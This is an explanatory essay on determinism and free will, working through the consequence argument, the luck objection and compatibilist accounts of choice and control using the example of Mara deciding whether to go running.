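# Determinism and the sense of choice: compatibilism and the direction of time

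## Determinism, brains and the experience of choosing

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time. If it is true, it covers what people want, decide and do. Yet someone making up their mind usually feels that more than one course is open and that the choice is theirs. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether determinism is compatible with the truth of that feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) contrasts the Stoic Chrysippus with Epicurus. Chrysippus thought that causes determine every choice, but that an action is still "up to" a person when it results from that person's own choosing. Epicurus rejected determinism and held that atoms now and then swerve slightly from their usual paths. Scholars dispute whether he proposed the swerve to make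 room for free will.

Suppose Mara is lying in bed at 7:00, deciding whether to go running. It rained overnight, and she thinks about wet shoes, how good she felt after her last run, and how warm the bed is. Then she makes up her mind. If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the state of her brain at 6:00, when she was still asleep, had already fixed what she would do.

### What determinism claims

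"Fixed" here means something close to "logically entailed." Carl Hoefer's *Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists two requirements for determinism: the world has a well-defined state at any given time, and there are laws of nature that hold at all places and times. The world is deterministic if its state at one time and the laws together logically entail its state at other times. The encyclopedia's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) puts the forward-looking half in terms of possible worlds: under determinism, any world with our laws that exactly matches ours at one moment also matches it at every later moment. Neither wording mentions pushing or compelling. Some philosophers think laws make things happen, while others, following David Hume, think laws are the best summary of what does happen. Either group can accept or deny determinism.

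Fatalism, unlike determinism, holds that certain events will happen whatever anyone does. If Mara were fated to run, she would run even if she decided to stay in bed. If she is merely determined to run, her decision is one of the steps that lead from the state at 6:00 to her running, and without it she would normally have stayed in bed. People on both sides of the free will dispute widely accept this distinction.

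The claim about Mara's brain at 6:00 is shorthand. A phone call at 6:50 might change her plans, and her sleeping brain need not contain any trace of it. Hoefer's entry gives the example of a woman who stays outdoors a little longer to admire a bright star. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not fix that she would, because the star's light had not yet arrived. Since no influence travels faster than light, fixing events a month ahead requires the state of a sphere one light-month in radius. For Mara's hour, the radius is one light-hour, which is enough to include Jupiter. The example therefore treats her surroundings, including the puddles, as given, and refers to her brain because the deciding happens there.

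The choice of 6:00 is arbitrary. The state of the whole world in 1900 would do as well, and that is the version people find unsettling. Hoefer describes a man who goes to the fridge for a beer because the game is on and he feels thirsty. Those causes look like his reasons for going, but it seems to be a different kind of fact that the state of the world in 1900 entails the trip.

### Prediction

Determinism is a claim about the laws of nature, whereas prediction depends on what somebody knows and can calculate. Discussions of determinism often turn to prediction largely because of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Early in the nineteenth century, he imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the future as well as the past. This is a poor definition of determinism, because laws can hold even when nobody is able to predict anything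 from them. Allori and Bricmont (2025) remark in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* that the planets obeyed the law of gravitation long before anyone knew it.

A deterministic system can still be unpredictable. Hoefer's entry describes an idealised, frictionless billiard table with a rounded obstacle on it. Two almost identical shots stay close together while the ball bounces off the straight walls, but each collision with the obstacle widens the gap, and after several collisions the paths no longer resemble each other. Newton's laws fix every bounce, yet a player who measures the initial shot slightly wrong will badly mispredict where the ball ends up. Physicists call this sensitivity to small differences chaos. Conversely, a friend who knows Mara well may guess right about her runs nine times in ten, but that would hardly show that her brain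 is deterministic.

Hoefer (2016), reviewing *How Physics Makes Us Free* by the philosopher Jenann Ismael, recounts her example of a device wired to do the opposite of whatever a predictor announces. Laplace's intelligence could know everything about the device and still be unable to announce a correct forecast to it. People can behave this way too. If you tell Mara that she will stay in bed, she may get up to spite you. This is consistent with determinism, because the announcement is part of the state of the world that fixes what happens next.

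### Determination in both directions

The definition covers every other time, including earlier ones. Suppose someone throws a ball straight up at 20 metres per second. If we ignore the air and round gravity to 10 metres per second per second, the ball is 15 metres up after one second and still rising at 10 metres per second. From that height and speed, we can work back. One second earlier the ball was rising at 20 metres per second, so its average speed over that second was 15. It therefore rose 15 metres and started at height zero. The later state fixes the earlier one by the same law, and the calculation is no harder in this direction.

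The same is true of anything governed by laws that are deterministic towards the future and time-symmetric, meaning that they permit the reverse of any sequence of events they permit. Under such laws, only one past can fit the present. If two different pasts could lead to exactly the same present, the laws would also permit both histories in reverse. The reversed histories would start in the same state and then diverge, which determinism towards the future forbids. Hoefer's entry reports that a wide class of physical theories are deterministic in both directions if they are deterministic at all.

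So the complete state of the world at 7:00, together with the laws, fixes both Mara's brain state at 6:00 and the fact that rain fell in the night. The puddles alone would not fix that it rained, since a burst pipe leaves puddles too. Physicists distinguish a system's microstate, its exact physical state down to the last particle, from its macrostate, a coarse description that many exact states share. The two-way result concerns microstates, and "puddles on the road" is a macrostate.

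In the review, Hoefer notes that the usual worry about determinism can be reversed, since facts about the future, together with the laws, entail everything about the present and the past, including our actions. Yet hardly anyone feels that the future forces them to act. Philosophers know about this symmetry but tend to set it aside when they discuss free will, because the past seems settled and out of reach in a way that the future does not. The symmetry matters to those who argue that physics gives the past no priority, often by appealing to the block universe, the picture of past, present and future as equally real parts of one four-dimensional whole.

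### Whether brains are deterministic

Neurophysiologists find a great deal of irregularity in brains. Braun (2021) points out in *Stochasticity Versus Determinacy in Neurobiology* that the same neuron reacts differently each time an experimenter repeats an identical stimulus. Some of the irregularity begins in ion channels, the tiny gates in a cell's membrane that let charged atoms through. The voltage across the membrane sets how likely a channel is to be open, but nobody has found a pattern in when single channels switch. The noise does not always average out. In certain sensory cells of sharks, the voltage swings up and down close to the threshold for firing, and small random fluctuations determine which swings trigger an impulse. The gaps between impulses therefore cluster around whole-number multiples of one basic period.

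This is good evidence against a clockwork picture of neurons, but much weaker evidence against determinism. Braun attributes the noise to heat, which keeps molecules jostling one another, and sees no need to bring in quantum effects. In classical physics that jostling obeys deterministic laws, and responses to the same stimulus can differ because the molecules are in different positions in each trial. *Willed action, free will, and the stochastic neurodynamics of decision-making* (2012) describes brain function as "to some extent non-deterministic", but it defines the term by fluctuations of this kind, so a brain could be non-deterministic in that sense in a fully deterministic world.

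In fundamental physics, even Newton's mechanics, the usual model of determinism, has possible exceptions. The philosopher John Norton described a ball at rest on top of a specially shaped frictionless dome. The equations allow it to sit still for ever or to start sliding at any moment, though critics doubt that the dome is a proper Newtonian system. Quantum mechanics raises a larger doubt about determinism. Its central law, the Schrödinger equation, is deterministic and describes how a system's wave function, the mathematical object that represents its state, changes over time. But in the textbook version, a measurement interrupts this smooth change and the wave function "collapses" at random to one of the possible results, with the theory giving only the probability of each.

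Other versions of quantum mechanics have no fundamental randomness. On the many-worlds interpretation, collapse never happens, and every possible result occurs in some branch of reality. In the theory that Louis de Broglie proposed in the 1920s and David Bohm revived in 1952, particles have definite positions at all times, and a second deterministic equation governs their motion. Chance enters only because nobody can find out exactly where the particles are. Allori and Bricmont, who favour this theory, stress that it gives the same experimental predictions as the textbook one. Its weak point is that, as Hoefer notes, it does not yet offer an alternative to the quantum field theories of modern particle physics, and one attempt to extend it reintroduces randomness.

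Physicists disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics. When *Nature* surveyed more than 1,100 researchers, 36% chose the Copenhagen interpretation, which is traditionally associated with wavefunction collapse, according to The Quantum Insider's *A Century Into Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can’t Agree What It Means* (2025). Gizmodo's *After 100 Years of Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can’t Agree on Anything* reports that 15% chose many worlds and 7% chose the de Broglie–Bohm theory.

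Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Reframing the Free Will Debate* that the evidence already counts against determinism, in brains as well as atoms. Bell's theorem excludes theories in which no influence travels faster than light. It does not exclude Bohm's deterministic theory, in which each particle's velocity depends on where all the others are at that instant, so they go too far when they write that the theorem seems to rule out the hidden variables that would restore determinism. Their argument about precision is more interesting. An exact position needs infinitely many decimal places, they reason, and a finite region cannot hold infinite information, so physical quantities have no exact values. In a chaotic system such as a brain, the missing digits would eventually make a visible difference, so the present would not determine the future. A determinist can reply that having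 an exact position is not the same as storing information about it, and the question is probably still open.

People have reason to worry about whether their choices are free even if determinism is false. Hoefer's entry imagines a world in which particles pop into existence without a cause, but only once every thousand years within a region a thousand light-years in radius. Determinism is false there, but people would have almost as much reason to worry about their choices as they would if it were true. Many philosophers believe that actual brains are similar, because quantum events are random but the randomness almost vanishes at the level of neurons. Potter and colleagues disagree. If they are right, the laws might give Mara a 60% chance of running and a 40% chance of staying in bed. Both futures would then be possible, yet it is hard to see how a random event that settles which one happens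 would give her any more control than a determined one. Allori and Bricmont use similar odds to make this point. Defenders of undetermined choice answer that she exercises control in the act of choosing, so the objection is not decisive, but it does show that randomness alone does not give people what they want from free choice.

### Leeway and sourcehood

The philosopher Robert Kane finds two ideas in the feeling that a choice is up to us, and Timpe (2018), in *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will*, organizes the debate around them. Leeway is being able to do something other than what one does. Mara has leeway if, at 7:00, she really can either run or stay in bed. Sourcehood is being the origin of one's action rather than a link that passes on outside causes. Mara has sourcehood if the decision starts with her.

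A person can have leeway (the ability to do otherwise) without sourcehood (being the source of the action), or sourcehood without leeway. If someone has locked Mara's bedroom door without her knowing, and she stays in because she prefers to, she could not have left, yet staying seems to be her own doing. A random twitch could have gone otherwise, but it did not come from her in any sense worth having. Determinism appears to threaten leeway because nobody can change the past or the laws that together entail the action (the consequence argument). It also appears to threaten sourcehood because the causes of the action go back to before the agent was born. Experimenters have tried to test whether the ordinary feeling of choice includes a belief in either.

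Compatibilists hold that people can choose freely even if determinism is true. Incompatibilists deny this. Libertarians (unrelated to the political movement) are incompatibilists who believe that people do choose freely, and conclude that determinism is false. Hard determinists are incompatibilists who accept determinism and deny that anyone chooses freely. A few philosophers, including Galen Strawson, think free will is impossible whether or not determinism is true. As Timpe shows, both compatibilists and incompatibilists can base their views on leeway (the ability to do otherwise) or on sourcehood (being the source of one's actions), so two people who share a label may disagree about what free choice requires.

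There are four kinds of argument. The first is that a determined choice is not a real choice, because only one outcome was ever possible. The second is that a physical mechanism can decide for itself, because deciding consists of weighing reasons and acting on them. The third is that the past has no priority over the present in physics, so it did not settle our actions first. The fourth, which does not depend on physics, is that determinism makes no difference to someone who still has to decide.

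Determinism raises three questions about Mara's choice. Does she decide at 7:00 whether to get up, or had the state of the world at 6:00 already determined what she would do? Are her desires for fresh air and a warm bed her own if earlier causes produced them? And does any of this matter to her at 7:00, when she still has to get up or stay in bed?

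## The view that a determined choice is not open

Suppose Mara stays in bed and determinism is true. Most incompatibilists accept that her deliberation made a difference. But they deny that deciding to run was open to her, because the past and the laws of nature entailed her decision to stay, and she could do nothing about either. On this view, she made a choice only in the sense that a chess-playing computer makes one, a comparison from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

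In *Metaphysics*, Peter van Inwagen (2009) compares someone making a decision to a traveller hesitating at a fork in the road. People have free will, as he uses the term, if they are at least sometimes able to take more than one of the forks. If determinism is true, the road behind the traveller continues in only one way. This picture assumes that the past is fixed in a way that the future is not, which some compatibilists dispute. In his consequence argument, van Inwagen tries to reach the same conclusion without relying on the picture.

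### The consequence argument

On this view, if determinism is true, our actions follow from the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor what happened before we were born is up to us, so what follows from them, including what we do now, is not up to us either.

In *Thinking about Free Will*, van Inwagen recalls coming up with the argument in 1965, when a fellow graduate student told him that most philosophers thought free will and determinism were compatible. Carl Ginet published an early version the following year. Van Inwagen had great trouble publishing his own version, which came out in 1975, because journal referees considered its conclusion known to be false. Incompatibilism has since become much more respectable but is still a minority position. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, 59% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 14% libertarianism and 12% the view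 that there is no free will. Van Inwagen warns that the respondents did not all mean the same thing by these terms.

Van Inwagen illustrates the argument with Alice, a prisoner in a deterministic world who is going to remain in prison. A future in which she escapes must either break off abruptly from the actual past, follow from a past that differs from the actual one all the way back to the Big Bang, or obey different laws. He calls the actual past "Clio" and the actual laws "Nomos", so that the names still refer to them when Alice uses them in another possible future. If she can escape, she can bring about a future in which she could truthfully report a break with the past, or say that the past is not Clio or that the laws are not Nomos. He thinks she obviously cannot bring about any such future. If he is right, Mara could not have gone running, because a run would have required one of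 the same three departures.

### The formal version

Van Inwagen also set the argument out in logical notation, which makes it easier to see where a critic could object. He wrote N*p* for "*p*, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*". The symbol □*p* means that *p* is logically necessary, and *p* → *q* means "if *p*, then *q*". He proposed two rules:

- **Alpha:** from □*p*, infer N*p*. Nobody has a choice about a logical truth.
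- **Beta:** from N*p* and N(*p* → *q*), infer N*q*. If nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes, or about whether its explosion would end life on Earth, then nobody has a choice about whether life on Earth ends in that way.

Let H be the complete state of the world at some moment before there were any people, L all the laws of nature taken together, and P the fact that Mara stays in bed. H must not contain hidden information about later times. Van Inwagen (1975), in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, therefore requires that nothing about the world's state at other times should follow logically from its state at one time. It takes the laws to connect them. The derivation then has seven lines:

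1. □((H & L) → P). This is what determinism implies: the early state and the laws together entail that Mara stays in bed.
2. □(H → (L → P)). This is line 1 rearranged: given the early state, the laws lead to her staying in bed.
3. N(H → (L → P)). By alpha, nobody has a choice about the necessary truth in line 2.
4. NH. This is a premise: nobody has ever had a choice about the early state of the world.
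5. N(L → P). By beta, from lines 3 and 4.
6. NL. This is a premise: nobody has ever had a choice about the laws.
7. NP. By beta, from lines 5 and 6, nobody has ever had a choice about whether Mara stays in bed.

Any other truth could take the place of P, so if determinism is true, nobody has ever had a choice about anything. The derivation does not show that determinism is true, and libertarians and hard determinists can both use it.

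Van Inwagen claims only that nobody has a choice about the past and the laws, and uses beta to infer that nobody has a choice about their consequences, including Mara's staying in bed. This does not make her staying in bed logically necessary. The past and the laws entail it, but they could have been different, so what follows from them could have been different too. Because the argument relies on beta, much of the early criticism targeted beta.

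### The coin that nobody tossed

In 1996, Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that beta is invalid. They first noticed that alpha and beta together imply agglomeration, the principle that if nobody has a choice about *p*, and nobody has a choice about *q*, then nobody has a choice about whether both are true. The proof starts from the logical truth that if *p*, then if *q*, both are true. Alpha implies that nobody has a choice about this logical truth, and applying beta twice then gives agglomeration.

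They then described someone who does not toss a fair coin but could have. The coin does not land heads, and nobody has a choice about that, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads. The same is true of tails. Agglomeration then implies that nobody has a choice about whether the coin lands neither heads nor tails. But the person did have a choice, since tossing the coin would have made it land one way or the other. Agglomeration is therefore false, and since alpha looks secure, beta must be at fault, as van Inwagen conceded.

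*Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) argues that the result is less robust than philosophers have supposed. The counterexample works only if there is no fact about which way the untossed coin would have landed. On Robert Stalnaker's theory of counterfactuals (statements of what would have happened if something had been different), either the coin would have landed heads or it would not have, and beta is valid. However, few incompatibilists would want their case to depend on hidden facts about untossed coins, and van Inwagen instead changed the meaning of N.

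In van Inwagen's repaired version, a truth is "untouchable" if nobody has ever been able to do anything such that, if they had done it, the truth might have been false. The word "might" removes the counterexample. If someone had tossed the coin, it might have landed heads, so "the coin does not land heads" is not an untouchable truth, and the same applies to tails. Other counterexamples might still have turned up, though, and van Inwagen admitted to being much less confident of the new rule than he had once been of the old one.

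Hausmann (2025) argues in *How to Make Beta Better* that the worry about validity was unnecessary. His proof uses an equivalent definition by Michael Huemer, on which a truth is untouchable if it would still hold no matter what anyone did, among the things they are able to do. Suppose that *p* and "if *p*, then *q*" are both untouchable. If a person performed an action they are able to perform, both would still be true, and so would *q*, because it follows logically from them. This holds for every person and every such action, so *q* is untouchable too. The proof needs only a small and widely accepted part of the logic of counterfactuals, and it seems to settle the question of validity for this version.

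The new definition departs from the ordinary idea of having a choice. Hausmann gives the example of Bart, a barber who shaves himself. By this definition, Bart is able to falsify the claim that 2 + 2 = 5, simply because he is able to shave and the claim is false anyway. This oddity does not affect the argument, which is about truths. But people accept that they have no choice about the past in the everyday sense, and it does not automatically follow that they should accept the technical premise. Hausmann leaves open whether the premises about the past and the laws are true on the new definition.

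### Fixity and the freedom to add to the past

Once the argument is valid, it depends on two principles, which Tognazzini and Fischer state informally in *Incompatibilism and the Fixity of the Past*. According to the fixity of the past, people cannot do otherwise if doing so would require a different past. According to the fixity of the laws, they cannot do otherwise if doing so would require different laws. If determinism is true, either the past or the laws would have been different had Mara gone running, so the two principles together imply that she could not have gone running.

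Ginet combined the two in the idea that "freedom is freedom to add to the given past". He reasoned that if it is open to Mara at 7:00 to make the world contain a run, then it is open to her to make it contain everything that has already happened plus a run. *Does the Consequence Argument Beg the Question?* (2013) states this as a condition on ability: someone can do a thing only if doing it could continue the actual past under the actual laws. In a deterministic world, Mara's past has only one such continuation, in which she stays in bed.

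Compatibilists who say that Mara could have got up must reject at least one of the fixity principles. David Lewis rejected the fixity of the laws and Barry Loewer rejected the fixity of the past, but both denied that this gives people magical powers. *No Easy Compatibilism* notes that rejecting either principle has a theoretical drawback. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Ginet's Principle*, tries to show how serious the drawback is. In his example, it is already determined at 5:00 in the afternoon that Tim will drink a third martini at 7:07. Sophie, who believes in both determinism and free will, tells him the next day that he could have stopped at two. She must then believe that he was able to do something that he would not do unless a causally impossible event happened first. Van Inwagen regards this ability as the power to work miracles.

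He also suggests a reply for the compatibilist. Suppose it is determined that a window pane will never break. It would still break if someone threw a brick at it, and in that case it would not have been determined that it would never break. Similarly, if Tim had used his ability, he would have drunk two martinis, and it would not have been determined that he would drink three. Nobody will see a miracle, because determinism guarantees that such abilities go unused. This seems a good reply to the charge that compatibilists believe in something spectacular, but an incompatibilist can still doubt that someone in Tim's position has the ability at all. Van Inwagen concludes that the issue cannot be resolved and that philosophers can only weigh the drawbacks of each view.

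Tognazzini and Fischer also think the debate is at a stalemate, and they test this by examining Wesley Holliday's attempt to break it. Holliday argued for the fixity of the past from the principle that nobody can do the impossible. Nobody in any possible world does something inconsistent with that world's past, so he concluded that nobody can do anything inconsistent with the past. But running is possible for Mara, because there are possible worlds with a slightly different past in which she runs, and her run is consistent with the past of those worlds. It is inconsistent only with the past of the actual world. A compatibilist can count those other worlds as evidence of what she can do, and Tognazzini and Fischer argue that Holliday gives no independent reason for excluding them.

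Several compatibilists go further and say that the consequence argument begs the question, since anyone who accepts Ginet's principle has more or less accepted incompatibilism already. *Does the Consequence Argument Beg the Question?* replies that an argument begs the question only if its defenders have no reason to accept the premise apart from the conclusion. The charge seems too strong, because people believe that the past is over and done with before they ever think about determinism.

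But what they believe may be weaker than the argument needs. Everyone in this debate can agree that nothing Mara does at 7:00 will cause the past to be different. The consequence argument also requires that she cannot do anything which, if she did it, would mean that the past or the laws had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that common sense can be understood either way, and that only the stronger reading leads to incompatibilism. The argument therefore gives people who find the stronger reading obvious a good reason to be incompatibilists, but gives little reason to anyone else.

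### Illusion or evidence

Hard determinists conclude that the sense of choice is an illusion. In 1770, Baron d'Holbach compared a human being to a swimmer in a current who believes he is free because he is sometimes willing to go where the water takes him. The comparison fits fatalism better than determinism, because the current carries the swimmer along no matter what he decides. A more careful sceptic would say that Mara's decision has effects but that she is wrong to think she could have decided differently.

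Libertarians reason in the opposite direction. It seems to Mara that she can get up and that she can stay in bed. If she is right and the consequence argument is sound, then determinism is false. It would be remarkable if she could learn this about physics from how her choice seems to her. Sceptics answer that a deterministic brain could produce exactly the same feeling, in which case she cannot tell from the feeling which kind of brain she has.

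Libertarians need not rely on the sense of choice alone. Course notes from the University of Notre Dame describe van Inwagen's argument that nobody can try to decide between two actions without believing that both are possible. If so, everyone who deliberates must believe in free will, including philosophers who deny it, but the belief could still be false. Moral responsibility may be a better starting point. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, defends the thesis that people are responsible for what they have done only if they were able, on some occasion, to act otherwise. Anyone who is certain that some people deserve blame then has a reason to believe that people have sometimes been able to act otherwise, and an incompatibilist who believes this must reject determinism.

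Van Inwagen also thinks that free choices are rare. He argues that you cannot choose an option if the reasons for the other seem clearly stronger to you, and that if you answer the phone without thinking, you were not able to let it ring. Mara's decision might be free if the warm bed and the memory of her last run seem evenly matched, but not if it is pouring with rain and she has a fever. He thinks people can still be responsible for what they could not avoid doing, because of earlier choices. A politician who can no longer refuse a bribe may be to blame because he freely made the choices that corrupted him. The compatibilist philosopher Daniel Dennett thanked van Inwagen for what he took to be a reduction of incompatibilism to absurdity. If van Inwagen is right, people are often wrong to feel that they could have done otherwise, whether or not determinism is true.

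### The luck objection

Libertarians also have to answer the worry that an undetermined choice is a matter of chance and so under nobody's control. Van Inwagen calls this the *Mind* argument, after the journal that published many versions of it.

Although he is a libertarian, van Inwagen gave the objection its best-known form. Alice is deciding whether to lie or tell the truth, and nothing about her or the rest of the universe determines which she will do. She tells the truth. God then winds the universe back to the moment before her decision and lets it run forward again, over and over. Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) quotes van Inwagen's imagined results, in which Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times after about a hundred replays, and told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times after about a thousand. Anyone watching would conclude that the next result was a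 matter of chance. But the original decision was no different from the replays, so it must have been a matter of chance too.

The libertarian Roderick Chisholm held that the person causes the choice directly and that no earlier event causes her to do so. This does not obviously help, because the replay argument applies to his view as well, as other notes from the University of Notre Dame explain. On some replays Alice causes the brain event that leads to lying, and on others she causes the one that leads to telling the truth, with nothing beforehand to account for the difference. Shabo's challenge in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* is that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish undetermined actions from openly randomized outcomes, which nobody would count as free. If a device in Mara's brain made her run or stay in bed with the same odds as her undetermined deliberation, the libertarian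 would have to say what she has in ordinary deliberation that she would lack with the device.

Robert Kane probably has the best answer, which is that causes can make something happen without guaranteeing it. If Mara decides to run, the memory of how good her last run felt causes that decision, and if she decides to stay in bed, the warmth of the bed causes it. Either way she acts for a reason of her own, which would not be true if the device bypassed her reasons and moved her legs. A choice can therefore be undetermined without being an accident.

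Pruss (2022) also challenges the inference from the frequencies. Pruss argues that if Alice had made the same choice in every replay, that would count against her having control, and that if her choices had never settled into a stable proportion, that would either count against it or be neutral. Evidence cannot count against a hypothesis whichever way it turns out, so the stable frequencies must be neutral or even favour control. The claim about the unvarying choice is the weak point, because a person who would never betray a friend may be perfectly in control of her loyalty. Still, it is hard to see why a stable proportion should rule control out, since it measures only how often Alice lies, not what happens when she does.

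These replies make it plausible that an undetermined choice can belong to the person who makes it. They do not show that she has more control than she would in a deterministic world, where she could also act for her own reasons. Kane's account also does not make her the first cause of her choice, since her reasons have causes too. Indeterminism adds leeway, in that Mara could have gone running given the same past and the same laws. Whether she needs this leeway depends again on the fixity principles, because a compatibilist who rejects them thinks she could have gone running even if determinism were true. Van Inwagen accepts the principles and also takes the replay argument seriously. Tognazzini and Fischer report that he finds it utterly mysterious how anyone could have free will, because the arguments against it seem unanswerable whether determinism is true or false.

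## The view that a mechanism can decide for itself

The replay argument is a problem for libertarians because they, unlike compatibilists, need free choices to be undetermined. Many compatibilists hold that deciding is a causal process, and that someone whose brain carries it out decides for herself even if the process had to end as it did. To defend this view, they have to describe the process and show that it gives people control. They also have to explain in what sense Mara could have done otherwise, because the consequence argument seems to show that she could not.

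### Deciding as a causal process

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, describes deciding as a very simple two-stage process in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005). The agent first works out which actions are available and what each would lead to, then compares the results and takes the action that leads to the one it prefers. McCarthy writes Result(*a*, *s*) for the situation that follows if the agent does *a* in situation *s*. With two actions, the agent does *a*₁ if it prefers Result(*a*₁, *s*) to Result(*a*₂, *s*), and otherwise does *a*₂. In his example, a greedy man called John can end up with either $2 million or $1 million. Since John always prefers more wealth, he will take the action worth $2 million.

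The first stage lists what would follow from each action, and only the second stage determines which action will occur. A fully deterministic process can therefore contain and use a description of the world in which several things might happen next.

Suppose Mara gives fitness a weight of 5 and comfort a weight of 3. At 7:00 she thinks of two options, running and staying in bed. She predicts that running would fully satisfy her desire for fitness and do nothing for her comfort, and that staying in bed would do the reverse. Running scores (5 × 1) + (3 × 0) = 5, and staying in bed scores (5 × 0) + (3 × 1) = 3. Running has the higher score, so she gets up.

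The same procedure gives a different result if her wants or expectations differ. If she has slept badly and gives comfort a weight of 6, she stays in bed. She also stays in bed if she keeps her original weights but expects the puddles to force her home early, halving the run's benefit to her fitness.

| Mara's wants and expectations | Running | Staying | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness 5, comfort 3 | 5 | 3 | Runs |
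| Fitness 5, comfort 6 | 5 | 6 | Stays |
| Fitness 5, comfort 3, but she expects only half a run | 2.5 | 3 | Stays |

People do not consciously calculate like this in bed, and a brain may weigh options quite differently. The numbers only illustrate how a process can be deterministic at every step while its result depends on what the person wants and believes. The colour of the curtains is also part of the state of the world at 7:00, but a different colour would not have changed what she did.

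The physicist Arthur Eddington overlooked this kind of dependence. He asked what significance his struggle to give up smoking could have if the laws of physics already fixed that he would have a pipe in his mouth the next day. Hobart (1934), in *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It*, replied that this confuses determinism with fatalism, since the causes of tomorrow's pipe run through tonight's struggle. (Hobart was the pen name of the American philosopher Dickinson Miller.)

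### "Me" and "physics" as rival causes

A description like this can leave the impression that the weighing happens inside Mara without Mara doing anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, thinks in *Thou Art Physics* that people unconsciously picture "me" and "physics" as separate causes competing to determine the future, so that if physics determines all of it, nothing is left for "me" to determine. But a person doesn't compete with physics, because she is part of the physical world and her deliberation is one of the physical processes that produce the future.

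News reports of brain scans often conclude that your brain made a choice and you did not. It would be silly to ask whether your hand picked up a cup or your fingers, thumb and palm did, because anyone can see that the hand consists of those parts. Yudkowsky thinks the mistake is common with brains because nobody can see in the same way that a thought consists of atoms.

Hobart had made a similar diagnosis using a story about the arrival of the railway in a German village. The pastor showed his parishioners a locomotive and explained how its parts worked. They nodded along, then asked whether there wasn't a horse inside. Hobart thought libertarians were doing the same thing when they heard an account of wants, beliefs and preferences and then asked where the self that decided was. An inner self would not help, because either it would decide according to its own preferences, and the same account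 would apply to it, or its decision would come from nowhere.

This diagnosis explains a common confusion, but it does not answer van Inwagen's consequence argument. He can agree that Mara is a physical thing and that her own deliberation causes her to run. The argument's premises could be true even if nobody had ever pictured "me" and "physics" as rivals. The diagnosis is more effective against the feeling that a physical explanation of a choice leaves no role for the chooser.

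### Control

Hobart went further and argued that free will requires determinism. In his view, someone has the power to lift a lamp if the lamp rises when they grasp it and push upwards. If lamps rose and fell regardless of what people did, nobody would have this power, so the power consists in a law that connects one event with another. He thought the power to choose works the same way, so Mara has it because her choices follow her preferences. An undetermined choice would not come from anything she is or cares about, as if her legs had suddenly sprung up and carried her off. Yudkowsky reaches the same conclusion and suggests calling it "Requiredism", because choice and control require at least some patches of determinism.

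Control requires dependable connections, but these need not be perfectly deterministic. If Mara's legs did what she decided 99 times out of 100, she would have only slightly less control over them than she has now. Hobart held that any exception to determinism would be a loss of freedom, though he did not claim that there are no exceptions. Even his claim about freedom is too strong if Kane's reply to the luck objection succeeds, because an undetermined choice could still come from the person's own reasons.

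But control requires more than dependable causes. Someone who throws a ball causes its whole flight but cannot change it after letting go, whereas the pilot of a radio-controlled aeroplane can keep correcting its course. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, uses this contrast between ballistic flight and remote control to separate causation from control. He had set out the idea in *Elbow Room* (1984), where, roughly, A controls B if A can put B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. A controller therefore needs something like wants, and it also needs feedback, meaning information about what B is doing.

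By this definition, the past does not control Mara. The state of the world in 1900 may entail her run, but nothing in 1900 was aiming at the run or could check on her progress and correct it. Dennett compares the past to engineers whose spacecraft has drifted out of reach. Light from Earth still falls on the craft, so there is a causal link, but the engineers cannot steer it. Mara can steer herself, since she goes back for her keys if she notices on the stairs that she has forgotten them.

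Yee (1993), reviewing Dennett's *Elbow Room*, summarizes its main thesis as the claim that "bogeymen" have caused most of the fuss about free will. These are imaginary agents, such as a puppeteer or a surgeon who secretly controls people's brains. They would be frightening because they would have plans for their victims and adjust the strings when the victims resisted. People then transfer this fear to determinism, even though it has no plans. The neuroscientist Sam Harris objected that on Dennett's view a puppet is free as long as it loves its strings. Dennett accepted the description. He says that somebody who loves their strings will protect them from people who want to pull them, partly by keeping their thoughts private. He suspects that the wish to be completely unpredictable is an exaggerated form of this sensible wish for privacy.

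An incompatibilist can accept all of this and still think that Mara is not free. The incompatibilist's objection is that only one outcome was possible, which may be true even if nothing in the past intended to control her. Dennett's account of control is more useful for explaining how two fully determined people can differ in freedom. If a hypnotist has implanted Mara's decision and will implant it again whenever she wavers, she is under somebody else's control, unlike on an ordinary morning.

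Jenann Ismael agrees with much of this but thinks that Dennett underrates how far a person can act as a unit. Dennett often compares the mind to a termite colony, whose behaviour looks purposeful although each termite follows its own simple routine and none supervises the rest. On that comparison, the self is a convenient fiction for predicting what the colony will do. Ismael argues in *Self-organization and Self-governance* that there is a real difference between parts that produce a pattern without coordination and a system that coordinates its parts to pursue goals it has formed itself. She calls the second kind self-governing. A human being brings information together in an internal model of herself and her surroundings, and uses the model to guide her actions.

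Thirst and cold can each trigger a response without any of this. But suppose Mara has entered a race in May. Nothing in her bedroom at 7:00 represents the race except her own thinking, and she can weigh it against the warmth of the bed only because she thinks of herself as someone who will be at the starting line in a few months. Hoefer describes the capacities Ismael has in mind as making plans for the distant future and forming all-things-considered judgments that regulate action. These capacities are a matter of degree, since much of what people do is closer to what the termites do. Determinism does not rule them out, and Ismael's account needs no inner self of the kind Hobart mocked, because the whole organized system does the steering.

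### Three accounts of "could"

Compatibilists who want to keep leeway, and not just control, have to explain how Mara could have run on a morning when determinism guaranteed that she would stay in bed. In 1912, the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that "she could have" often means "she would have, if she had chosen to". Many statements of this kind remain true under determinism. Mara's legs work and the door is open, so she would have run if she had chosen to.

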